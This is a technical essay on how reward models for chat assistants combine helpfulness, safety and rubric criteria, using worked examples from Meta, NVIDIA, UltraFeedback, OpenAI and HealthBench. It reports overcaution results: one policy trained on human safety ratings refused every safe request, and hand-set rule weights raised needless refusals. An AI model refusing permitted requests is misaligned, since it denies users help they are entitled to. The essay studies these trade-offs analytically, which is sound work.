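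Those rates may also not apply to prompts without a tag, the only ones where the threshold makes a difference. Meta told its safety annotators to focus on adversarial prompts. If an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.16 for safety, its reward is its helpfulness score, with no deduction for the danger.

Switching between the two scores can also give an unsafe answer a higher reward than a safe one. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets only 0.10. The two scores come from different models, so 0.14 on one may not mean the same as 0.14 on the other.

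Meta's annotators chose between answers and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. Meta left out every comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and said it did so because it believed people will prefer safer responses. The annotators in those comparisons had not, though the belief may be true in general. The exclusion meant that the safety data never ranked an unsafe answer above a safe one, however helpful the unsafe answer was.

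Meta also mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training because this improved the model's accuracy when both answers were safe. On tagged prompts, where the reward doesn't use $H$, that 10% is one of the few ways helpfulness can affect the reward.

### NVIDIA's weights for HelpSteer2

NVIDIA's recipe has explicit weights. A reward model learned to predict all five of the HelpSteer2 ratings, and Wang and colleagues combined three of the predictions into what they call a goodness score:

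$$R = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Complexity and verbosity do not appear, so their weights are zero.

The researchers, not the annotators, set these weights. They picked the ones that best separated better answers from worse ones on RewardBench, a public test of reward models with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a chosen and a rejected answer. RewardBench is an outside standard for the weights, like the panel of physicians in the painkiller example.

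However, fitting weights to a benchmark leaves part of the decision to the people who built it. The overall RewardBench score gives equal weight to four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The safety category tests whether a reward model prefers refusals of unsafe requests. A developer who cared more about safety than about mathematics and coding could reasonably give that category more weight, and the search might then produce different weights for correctness and coherence.

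The weights also depend on the reward model. NVIDIA trained a larger one on the same ratings from the same annotators, and the search for the best weights gave different numbers. The difference therefore can't come from what people value in an answer.

It is also unclear whether the goodness score is the combination that performed best. When Wang and colleagues measured the smaller reward model on RewardBench, they used the same three weights plus 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity, and they say this set also came from a search for optimal weights. The two versions can score the same answers differently. Suppose two answers both get 4 out of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but one is simple and short, with 1 for complexity and 1 for verbosity, and the other is technical and long, with 4 for each. The training reward gives both answers 7.6, while the five-weight version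 gives the simple answer 7.75 and the technical one 8.2. Training on the five-weight version would therefore have rewarded a policy for writing like an expert, which the published reward doesn't do directly.

NVIDIA's annotation guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so the formula adds an overall rating to two of the factors that probably shaped it. Correctness counts once directly and again through its influence on helpfulness. Because the helpfulness and correctness ratings are very closely correlated, the weights are a poor guide to how much influence each one has. The formula also leaves out the annotators' pass-or-fail safety rating, which an answer could fail for a single curse word.

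NVIDIA used other definitions of a good answer in the same project. For one round of training, it took 7,221 pairs of answers and preferred whichever answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating, which gave helpfulness all the weight. Another method, SteerLM, trains a model to write answers with whatever ratings the user requests. NVIDIA requested 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 on complexity and verbosity, because this produced better answers than requesting 4 on all five.

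With a verbosity target of 2, an answer counts as worse if it is too long or too short. A weighted sum can't express that, because a positive weight on verbosity always favours longer answers and a negative weight always favours shorter ones. A weight of zero avoids both problems but ignores length.

Wang and colleagues compare models trained by different methods, but not models trained with different weights, so their results can't show whether a weight of 0.8 for correctness makes a better assistant than 0.5 would.

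### Equal weights in UltraFeedback

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives equal weight to instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset has 63,967 instructions and four answers to each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four attributes. The researchers averaged the four ratings, so each had a weight of 0.25, and used the averages to decide which answer in a pair was better. They then trained a reward model on the pairs.

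UltraFeedback has GPT-4 rate four aspects of each answer separately to make the task less ambiguous, but that isn't a reason to weight the aspects equally. Suppose one answer gets 2 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else, while another gets 4 for everything. With equal weights, the less truthful answer scores higher, averaging 4.25 against 4. If truthfulness counted double, its average would fall to 3.8, below the other answer's 4.

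The effect of equal weights also depends on how the designers divide quality into aspects. Truthfulness here means that an answer is consistent with the instructions, the facts and itself, while honesty means that it expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge. If the researchers had treated these as one aspect, it would have had a third of the weight instead of the half that the two have together. Harmlessness is not one of the four aspects. The researchers also added Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to the reward model's training data, but not its harmlessness comparisons.

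HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback define helpfulness differently. In HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's annotators used it as their overall judgment of an answer. UltraFeedback treats it as one of four aspects and rates instruction-following separately. A useful answer that ignored a requested format could therefore score high on helpfulness in UltraFeedback but lose points for it in HelpSteer2.

Cui and colleagues compared a reward model trained on averaged ratings with one trained on a single overall score from GPT-4. Across four sets of human preferences, the model trained on averaged ratings was right 71.0% of the time and the other 69.9%. Most of the gap came from one dataset, where the accuracies were 65.2% and 62.0%.

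It is hard to credit the averaging for this. The researchers gave GPT-4 all four answers together for the aspect ratings but one at a time for the overall score, and they suggest that this may have made the aspect ratings more consistent. They also didn't try unequal weights, so the result is some evidence that equal weights are good enough to predict these human choices, but not that they are better than other weights.

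### OpenAI's product

In August 2025, OpenAI published a recipe that multiplies instead of adding. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method that the company used for GPT-5. For safety-related prompts, the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets $s = 1$ and a severe or definite violation gets $s = 0$. Borderline, low-severity violations fall in between.

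The table compares the product with the two weighted sums from the painkiller example. Besides answers A and B, it includes a bare refusal and a fully helpful answer that seriously violates the policy. All the scores are invented.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Sum, safety weight 0.3 | Sum, safety weight 0.6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, thorough | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B, cautious | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
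| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Serious violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

With a safety weight of 0.3, the serious violation beats the cautious answer because its helpfulness makes up for its safety score of zero. A safety weight of 0.6 prevents this, but the bare refusal then beats the thorough answer. When the weighted scores are added, any perfectly safe answer earns at least the safety weight, however useless it is. Multiplying the two scores avoids both problems because an answer with a zero on either score earns nothing.

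Raising helpfulness by 0.1 always increases a sum by 0.1 times the helpfulness weight. It increases a product by $0.1 \times s$, so the gain is large for a safe answer and zero for a seriously unsafe one. Yuan and colleagues give a similar reason for the design, which is that only an answer that is both helpful and safe should be able to earn a high reward.

A product also has weights, though they are less obvious. The formula is $h^a s^b$ with both exponents set to 1, which is as much a choice as giving two items equal weights. Lowering $b$ to 0.5 makes the safety score count for less, and answer A then wins with 0.57 to answer B's 0.47.

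Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero. Adding 0.5 to every helpfulness score could change the rankings under a product, though not under a weighted sum. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so raw scores from the reward models that Meta and Anthropic trained this way would not be suitable for multiplying. OpenAI can multiply its scores because it defines what 0 and 1 mean.

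OpenAI changed the items as well as the formula. An answer gets a high helpfulness score if it does well at either doing what the user asked or helping indirectly, with a reasoned refusal and safe alternatives. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had similarly hoped that models would respond to harmful requests by explaining the problem, like a hostage negotiator. But their crowdworkers had always chosen the more harmful reply, so the data held few examples of good replies.

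It also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously the model had to refuse if a prompt sought anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, refusal depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a general overview of how car thieves operate became acceptable. This change could move an answer from unsafe to safe without altering any weight.

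To test the new method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new training and one with the older training, which rewards correct refusals. Human reviewers then compared the two models' answers. OpenAI used 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour for this comparison and a second one between o3 and GPT-5. The reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the older method. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. They also preferred the new model when asked which answer better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. OpenAI's automatic graders gave broadly similar results, apart from a small decline in safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

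The question about balance is valuable because reviewers judged the trade-off by a standard outside the formula, without seeing OpenAI's policy. But the two models differed in all of their safety training, including the example answers used before reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not report a version trained with a weighted sum of the same two scores, so the experiment supports the new safety training as a whole but gives little evidence about multiplying the scores in particular.

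### Priorities without numbers

Developers also describe the behaviour they want in words, usually as an order of priorities, but a formula can depart from that order. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". Taken literally, this means that no answer that breaks the policy should get a higher reward than one that follows it. Yet an answer with a minor violation might score 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.72, while a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. OpenAI may well consider this a sensible trade, but a reader who had seen only the stated aim would not expect it.

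Written policies can also shape a model without designer-set weights. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives a model the relevant policy along with a prompt, records its reasoning and answer, and removes the unsafe answers. It then trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy. The policy's wording matters a great deal at this stage, but nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a violation until the reward models start scoring answers.

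Anthropic's description of a model from the same year is less specific. According to Yuan and colleagues, the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the developer's report on the model's training and testing) says that Anthropic preferred responses that complied with its policies and were more helpful. They add that Anthropic did not explicitly optimise a combined score, but that its preferences balanced the two qualities implicitly. Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores would fit this description, as would a threshold or a weighted sum with a large safety weight. These rules can rank the same two answers differently, as the painkiller example shows.

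Outsiders cannot calculate most rewards, even when the formula is published. OpenAI's safety score depends on a content policy that the company calls internal. Meta published its threshold, but Cui and colleagues note that it did not publish the reward models whose scores the threshold applies to. NVIDIA was more open with HelpSteer2, releasing the ratings, the code and the weights.

Wang and colleagues complain that most developers say little about their preference data. Meta, for example, reported using 10 million samples to train Llama 3 but gave few other details. The mix of data can have the same effect as a weight, as it did at Anthropic in 2022. A developer could therefore publish its exact formula and still keep part of its definition of a good answer private by not saying how many comparisons of each kind went into the reward models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all released newer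 models since these recipes appeared, and the old numbers may not apply to them.

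## Published recipes for rubric rewards

Setting a rubric's weights involves writing the criteria, ranking them by importance, and turning the ranking into numbers. For UltraFeedback, one research team did all of this when it picked four attributes and averaged them. With rubrics, physicians, a language model, a research team or a fitting procedure may handle different steps, so the weights in a single reward can have more than one source.

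### Rule-Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a safety reward whose weights were not set by hand. The aim was a chatbot that would refuse unsafe requests in a particular style and answer everything else. The researchers started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a second score built from 21 *propositions*, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it contains disallowed content. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true.

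OpenAI's example policy sorts requests into three kinds. The model should flatly refuse some (a hard refusal), decline others with sympathy (a soft refusal, for example when a user talks about self-harm), and comply with the rest. The same proposition can count for or against an answer depending on the kind of request. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but is a flaw in a hard one.

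Rules then combine the propositions into five classes of answer:

- ideal, which has the desired behaviour and no disallowed content
- minimum acceptable style, which has the desired behaviour with some flaws of style
- unacceptable, which has undesired behaviour but makes sense and contains nothing disallowed
- illogical, which does not follow from the conversation
- disallowed, which contains disallowed content.

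The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{help}} + w_1 \phi_1 + \dots + w_N \phi_N$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the helpfulness model's score and each $\phi$ is the probability of a proposition or a class. For a hard refusal $N$ is 20, made up of 15 propositions and the five classes.

To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the chatbot should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and an answer with the disallowed content. The rules rank the four. For every pair in which answer $a$ ranks above answer $b$, the fitting procedure tries to minimise

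$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

which reaches zero once $a$ beats $b$ by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 5 to instructions for a bomb and 2 to a polite refusal. The refusal then has to gain at least 4 more points from the weighted propositions and classes than the instructions do. If a different helpfulness model gave the instructions only 3, a difference of 2 would be enough. The same ranking can therefore produce different weights, because the weights also have to make up for the helpfulness model's preferences.

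The ranking also doesn't show how much worse one answer is than another, and the procedure uses the same margin of 1 whether the worse answer is a slightly preachy refusal or a set of bomb instructions. Many sets of weights can meet that margin for every pair, and a setting that favours small weights helps to narrow the choice. Mu and colleagues used the strongest version of that setting that didn't increase ranking errors on test data.

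This moves the designer's main choice from the weights to the ranking. Somebody had to decide that a hard refusal needs an apology and that citing a safety policy makes it worse. Refitting the weights would only enforce those rules again, so a user who is tired of apologetic chatbots should object to the rules themselves. Mu and colleagues say little about who should make the rules. They assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and produced the policies, and they treat that process as outside the scope of their work.

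They also tried setting the weights by hand, with 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for minimum acceptable style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical answer, and −1 for a disallowed one. Another version multiplied all four weights by ten. The helpfulness score stayed the same size, so the rules counted for ten times as much relative to it. Under GRPO, the change would make no difference if the reward were made only of rubric items.

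| Weights | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the ranking | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% |

(The original table seems to have these two column headings swapped. The figures here follow the paper's text, which reports that hand-set weights led to more needless refusals and could increase safety.) A company that worried more about harmful answers than needless refusals could reasonably prefer the last row. The fitted weights match the ranking better because they were fitted to it, but the ranking doesn't determine how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

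The main comparison was with a reward model trained on human safety ratings. Annotators had scored answers from 1 to 7 under detailed instructions. The first policy trained on their data refused every safe request in the test, although the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. This happened because too few examples showed a refusal as the wrong response. Only a third of the safe prompts included such an example. Anthropic's early assistant had a similar problem with the mix of its data.

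After OpenAI corrected the data, the human-data model gave no disallowed content in a human evaluation but answered only 84.7% of the safe requests. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards scored about 97% on both measures. These results are good evidence that explicit rules can make a model do what its designers want. But the evaluators were researchers on the team who knew the policies well, so the results don't independently show that the designers wanted the right thing.

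### Labels and numbers in Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues gave the ranking to a language model and kept the numbers for themselves. For their medical questions, GPT-4o read each question with a reference answer, wrote the criteria, and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers then gave every label a fixed number:

| Label | Share of medical criteria | Weight |
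|---|---|---|
| Essential | 30.7% | 1.0 |
| Important | 34.1% | 0.7 |
| Optional | 22.1% | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | 13.1% | 0.9 |

A pitfall is a common mistake. The researchers phrase pitfalls positively in training, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. They say the weights are unequal because factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as style, but they don't explain why Important should be worth 0.7 rather than 0.5.

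The researchers' prompt also limited how the language model could assign labels. It defined an Essential criterion as a critical fact or safety check whose absence makes the response invalid. The formula, however, doesn't invalidate a response that misses one. It divides the weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight, so the response loses 1.0 out of that total and can still get credit for all the other criteria.

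For example, one question in the dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

The table shows the seven criteria, slightly shortened, with two invented answers. The full-dose answer applies the formula and tells the doctor to give all 780. The cautious answer recommends about 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

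| Criterion | Label | Weight | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then adjusts the dose | Important | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
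| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes |

The weights add up to 5.3. The full-dose answer earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0, for a reward of 2.0/5.3 = 0.38. The cautious answer earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6, for a reward of 0.49.

If GPT-4o had labeled the recommended dose Important, the total weight would be 5.0, and the rewards would be 0.40 for the full-dose answer and 0.46 for the other. If it had labeled the dose Optional, the full-dose answer would score higher, 0.43 to 0.41. Optional would be an odd label for a dose, but the mistake could go unnoticed because nobody checks 20,000 rubrics by hand to the standard of a hospital protocol.

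The numbers assigned to the labels also affect how the answers compare. In response to the same prompt, GPT-4o also gave its own numerical weights, which the researchers collected but did not use in training. For these criteria, it gave 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, in the order of the table, with a deduction of 1 for the pitfall. With these weights, the two answers tie at 9 points out of a possible 22. The result changes because GPT-4o's deduction for the pitfall was a fifth of the weight of an Essential criterion, while the researchers' deduction was nine-tenths.

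The judge can also affect which answer earns the higher reward. The fourth criterion requires the calculation steps followed by a safer dose. A lenient judge might give the full-dose answer credit for the steps alone. That would raise its reward to 2.7/5.3 = 0.51 and put it ahead of the cautious answer, even with the same weights.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version that gives the labels no numerical weights. The judge receives the whole list of criteria with their labels and rates the answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. A judge could then give the full-dose answer a 2 because the dose is dangerous, whatever else the answer gets right. The judge still weighs the criteria, but nobody can see how much the dose counted or check that it counts equally in the next answer. The researchers consider fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to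 tune, and the whole-list version did somewhat better in their training runs.

*MetaRubric* still used labels in 2026. A language model marked each criterion as something an answer must have, should have or would be nice to have, or as a contraindication. If the question already had a rubric, the model was instructed to preserve that rubric's priorities. A physician's ranking might then survive in the labels, even though someone else chooses each label's weight.

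### HealthBench's points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how chatbots handle medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the physicians came from 60 countries.

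Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and never zero. A negative criterion describes a fault, and an answer "meets" it by having the fault. If $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score for one conversation is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j p_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, p_j > 0} p_j}$$

Assigning points ranks the criteria and sets their relative weights in one step. A physician who gives one criterion 9 points and another 6 makes the first count one and a half times as much as the second.

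Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case while testing their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint, and that the patient's blood pressure is still falling after treatment with clotting factor. The rubric has four criteria:

- +10 for telling the clinician to call for help within the first one or two sentences
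- −10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help
- +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation
- +8 for recommending clotting factor with a specific dose.

The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. Its score was (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12. If the physician had set the penalty at −5, the score would have been 2/25 = 0.08.

Two of these criteria concern whether the answer mentions calling for help. An answer that gets everything else right but omits this scores (7 + 8 − 10)/25 = 0.20, so mentioning it is worth 20 of the 25 available points, twice what its own +10 suggests. The physician may have wanted exactly that in an emergency, but readers have to look at all the criteria together to find the full weight of a call for help.

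Other rubrics look less deliberate. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training, prints three criteria for a conversation with a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gets 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more phone calls. It loses 5 points for failing to advise seeing a professional if numbness develops or if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse.

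On these three criteria alone, an answer with posture advice and the phone-call tip but no warning scores (9 + 6 − 5)/15 = 0.67. An answer with posture advice and the warning but no phone-call tip scores 9/15 = 0.60. If the penalty were 7 instead of 5, the first answer would score 0.53, below the second. The rest of the rubric could change the totals, but few physicians would probably defend preferring the phone-call tip to the warning.

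The published figures on agreement don't help with this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria and found an overall disagreement rate of 22.5%. The rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for criteria about asking the user for missing information, and was 25.8% for emergency referrals.

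These physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, not how many points the criterion deserved. Two of them could agree that an answer recommends phone calls even if one would give that 6 points and the other none.

### From test scores to training rewards

OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but researchers now also train models on it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of its conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. *Health-SCORE* (2026) compared its own reward with training directly on HealthBench's rubrics. When the same physicians' point values serve as both reward and test, a rising score shows that the policy has learned to satisfy their weighting, but it can't show whether that weighting is good.

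A recipe can use HealthBench conversations without using the physicians' points. *RubricsTree* (2026) trained on conversations from a part of HealthBench where physicians strongly agreed about the criteria, but it scored the answers against criteria from its own system and set the weights automatically.

Small differences in the scoring formula can also matter more in training than in testing. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a procedure that raises any negative answer score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes one that lets a conversation keep a negative score, and only the average over all conversations cannot fall below zero.

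In the haemophilia case, the assistant's answer scored −0.12, and an answer with no useful advice would score −10/25 = −0.40. If each answer's score had a floor of zero, both would earn the same reward, and training would not favour the one that at least mentioned fluids.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns each penalty into a credit for avoiding the fault and includes those credits in the maximum score. The assistant's answer would then get 7/35 = 0.20 instead of −0.12. The new formula adds 10 points to every answer's total and divides it by 35 instead of 25, so the order of the answers and their advantages under GRPO stay the same, as long as no score hits a floor. Gunjal and colleagues' positive phrasing of pitfalls works the same way.

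### What model developers disclose

Research papers on rubric rewards often publish their weights, because the reward is their subject. It is harder to find out how AI companies use rubrics in their own products. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have described rubric rewards for major models without giving fixed weights for the criteria.

Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi K2 judged its own answers. One instance of the model wrote answers and another compared them in pairs against rubrics Moonshot had set beforehand, according to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). A core rubric covered the main behaviours the company wanted, such as clarity and relevance. Other rubrics were meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and Moonshot's data team wrote more for particular kinds of instruction.

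Outsiders can therefore read some of Kimi K2's criteria and know roughly who wrote them, but Moonshot has no list of weights to publish. Moonshot could mark a rubric as mandatory, but the model could still weigh it against preferences it had already learned. The model learned those preferences partly from public and in-house datasets of human choices, which Moonshot used to prepare it for judging, so the mix of datasets may have acted as an unwritten weight.

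*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in less detail. For tasks that a program can't easily check, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that return a single number and trained with "rubric-guided" data instead. The policy acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small set of human annotations. Its account of the method doesn't state who wrote the rubrics, how they ranked the criteria, or whether the criteria had weights.

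DeepSeek's judge learns during training, so it might weigh the same criteria differently at the end than at the start. Even if DeepSeek published every rubric, an outsider would also need a copy of the judge from each stage to reconstruct what counted as a good answer.

If the judge can give partial credit, designers also need to disclose how much that credit is worth. *DR Tulu* (2025), which reports on a model that searches for sources and writes long, cited answers, has its judge score each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, so a half-satisfied criterion earns half its weight. Half credit makes sense when a list of examples is missing a few items, but less sense when a drug dose is only half right.

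## Mathematical analysis and rescoring tests of how weights change rankings

Developers have published quite different weights, but the differences matter only if they change which answers rank higher. Anyone can check this without training a model by taking a fixed set of answers and item scores, adding up the scores under two sets of weights, and counting how often two answers switch order. They can also predict much of the result with algebra.

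### How far two totals can disagree

Suppose every answer has two item scores, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. One designer uses weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another uses $b_1$ and $b_2$. Multiplying out the two totals gives their covariance:

$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + r(a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1)$$

The variance of the first total is $a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 2r a_1 a_2$, and the second has the same form. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the totals:

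$$\rho = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + r(a_1 b_2 + a_2 b_1)}{\sqrt{(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 2r a_1 a_2)(b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2r b_1 b_2)}}$$

For two designers with nearly reversed priorities, whose weights are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), this simplifies to $(0.32 + 0.68r)/(0.68 + 0.32r)$. The table gives the result for three values of $r$, along with the milder disagreement from the painkiller example, where the safety weight was 0.3 or 0.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of all pairs have opposite orders under the two totals.

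| Correlation between items | (0.8, 0.2) against (0.2, 0.8) | Pairs reversed | (0.7, 0.3) against (0.4, 0.6) | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.943 | 0.98 | 7% | 0.99 | 3% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 34% | 0.84 | 18% |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 51% | 0.59 | 30% |

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, so two designers could divide the weight between these attributes differently and still rank nearly all of the answers the same way. If the correlation were −0.5, knowing which answer one designer prefers would not help predict which the other prefers.

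The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness among answers to the same prompt probably depends on the prompt. Almost every answer to a request for a cake recipe is harmless, so the safety weight barely affects their ranking. When someone asks for help with a weapon, the most helpful answers are also the most dangerous, so the correlation is negative. The early Anthropic result is consistent with this, since preference models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did worse than chance on the other kind.

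Rubrics have more items, and there the weights may matter less than they seem to. If $K$ standardised items all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, and the weights add up to 1, the correlation between the weighted total and a plain average is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{(1-r)/K + r}{(1-r)\sum_k w_k^2 + r}}$$

The sodium bicarbonate rubric had seven criteria with weights from 0.3 to 1.0. Even if the criteria were uncorrelated, the weighted total would correlate at 0.96 with a simple count of criteria met, provided the verdicts varied equally across criteria. At that correlation, the two scores would rank roughly one pair of answers in eleven in opposite orders. The weights can still decide an important comparison. The full-dose answer and the cautious answer each met three criteria, so a simple count would have tied them, and the weights decided which one training would favour.

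### When equal weights are good enough

In the 1970s, psychologists were interested in the same algebra for predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several test scores. They usually used regression, which finds the weights that best fit the outcomes in a sample. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that under very general circumstances, equal weights predict almost as well in that sample. Equal weights are also more robust, because fitted weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample.

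The correlation between totals explains why. If the total with the best possible weights has a correlation of $R$ with an outcome, any other weighted total's correlation with that outcome is $R$ multiplied by its correlation with the best total. Suppose $R$ is 0.6 and a researcher uses weights of (0.2, 0.8) when the best are (0.8, 0.2). If the items are correlated at 0.943, the total's correlation with the outcome falls only from 0.60 to 0.59. It falls to 0.28 if the items are uncorrelated, and to about −0.02, which gives the total almost no predictive value, if they are correlated at −0.5.

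In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes gave each weight the correct sign but a random size. These formulas did better than human judges in a variety of situations. Dawes's later article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), presents evidence that formulas with equal or intuitively chosen weights beat clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome.

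This work depends on having an outcome to predict, such as a student's grades. A total score that defines "helpful" has no such outcome unless the developer supplies one, so the work doesn't show that developers can ignore the weights.

Dawes also coded every predictor so that higher values went with higher values of the outcome. Predictors coded this way often correlate positively with one another, which is the favourable case in the table. Helpfulness and harmlessness can both fit this coding, since more of either makes an answer better, but a more helpful answer to a dangerous request can still be less harmless. When the two items correlate at −0.5, the totals from weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) are almost uncorrelated, even though all the weights are positive. Equal weights are not a safe compromise in that case, because their total correlates at only 0.69 with either of the others,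 compared with 0.99 when the items correlate at 0.943.

One application in the 1979 article, using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police, looks more like a training reward. A bullet that stops an attacker more reliably may also do more damage to whoever it hits, and no later measurement can show how much extra damage is acceptable for a given gain in stopping power. Choosing equal weights is therefore a judgment about the trade-off that people can reasonably reject.

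### Nominal and effective weights

So far, both items have had the same spread, but real items often don't. If answers score almost the same on an item, that item does little to separate them, whatever its weight. The weight a designer assigns to an item is its *nominal weight*, and the item's actual influence on the total is its *effective weight*.

NVIDIA's reward for HelpSteer2 is a good example because Wang and colleagues report how widely the human ratings varied. The table shows each nominal weight multiplied by the standard deviation of the corresponding ratings.

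| Attribute | Nominal weight | Share | Standard deviation | Weight × spread | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 34% | 1.270 | 0.826 | 39% |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 42% | 1.269 | 1.015 | 48% |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 24% | 0.649 | 0.292 | 14% |

Coherence has nearly a quarter of the nominal weight but about a seventh of the effective weight, because its ratings varied so little.

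Correlation reduces coherence's influence further. Helpfulness and correctness rise and fall almost together, so they reinforce each other in the total, while coherence tracks them less closely. One measure of this effect is each attribute's share of the total's variance, $w_i \,\text{Cov}(x_i, R)/\text{Var}(R)$. NVIDIA's table doesn't include the correlation between correctness and coherence, which is required for the calculation, but the correlations of each with helpfulness imply that it lies between 0.18 and 0.76. Anywhere in that range, coherence's share of the variance is between 7% and 11%.

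These are spreads of human ratings. In training, NVIDIA applied the weights to its reward model's predictions for new answers, which may have different spreads. When an attribute is hard to predict, a model's predictions tend to stay near the average, so the hardest attributes may vary least. NVIDIA also standardised the total before reinforcement learning, but that leaves each attribute's share unchanged.

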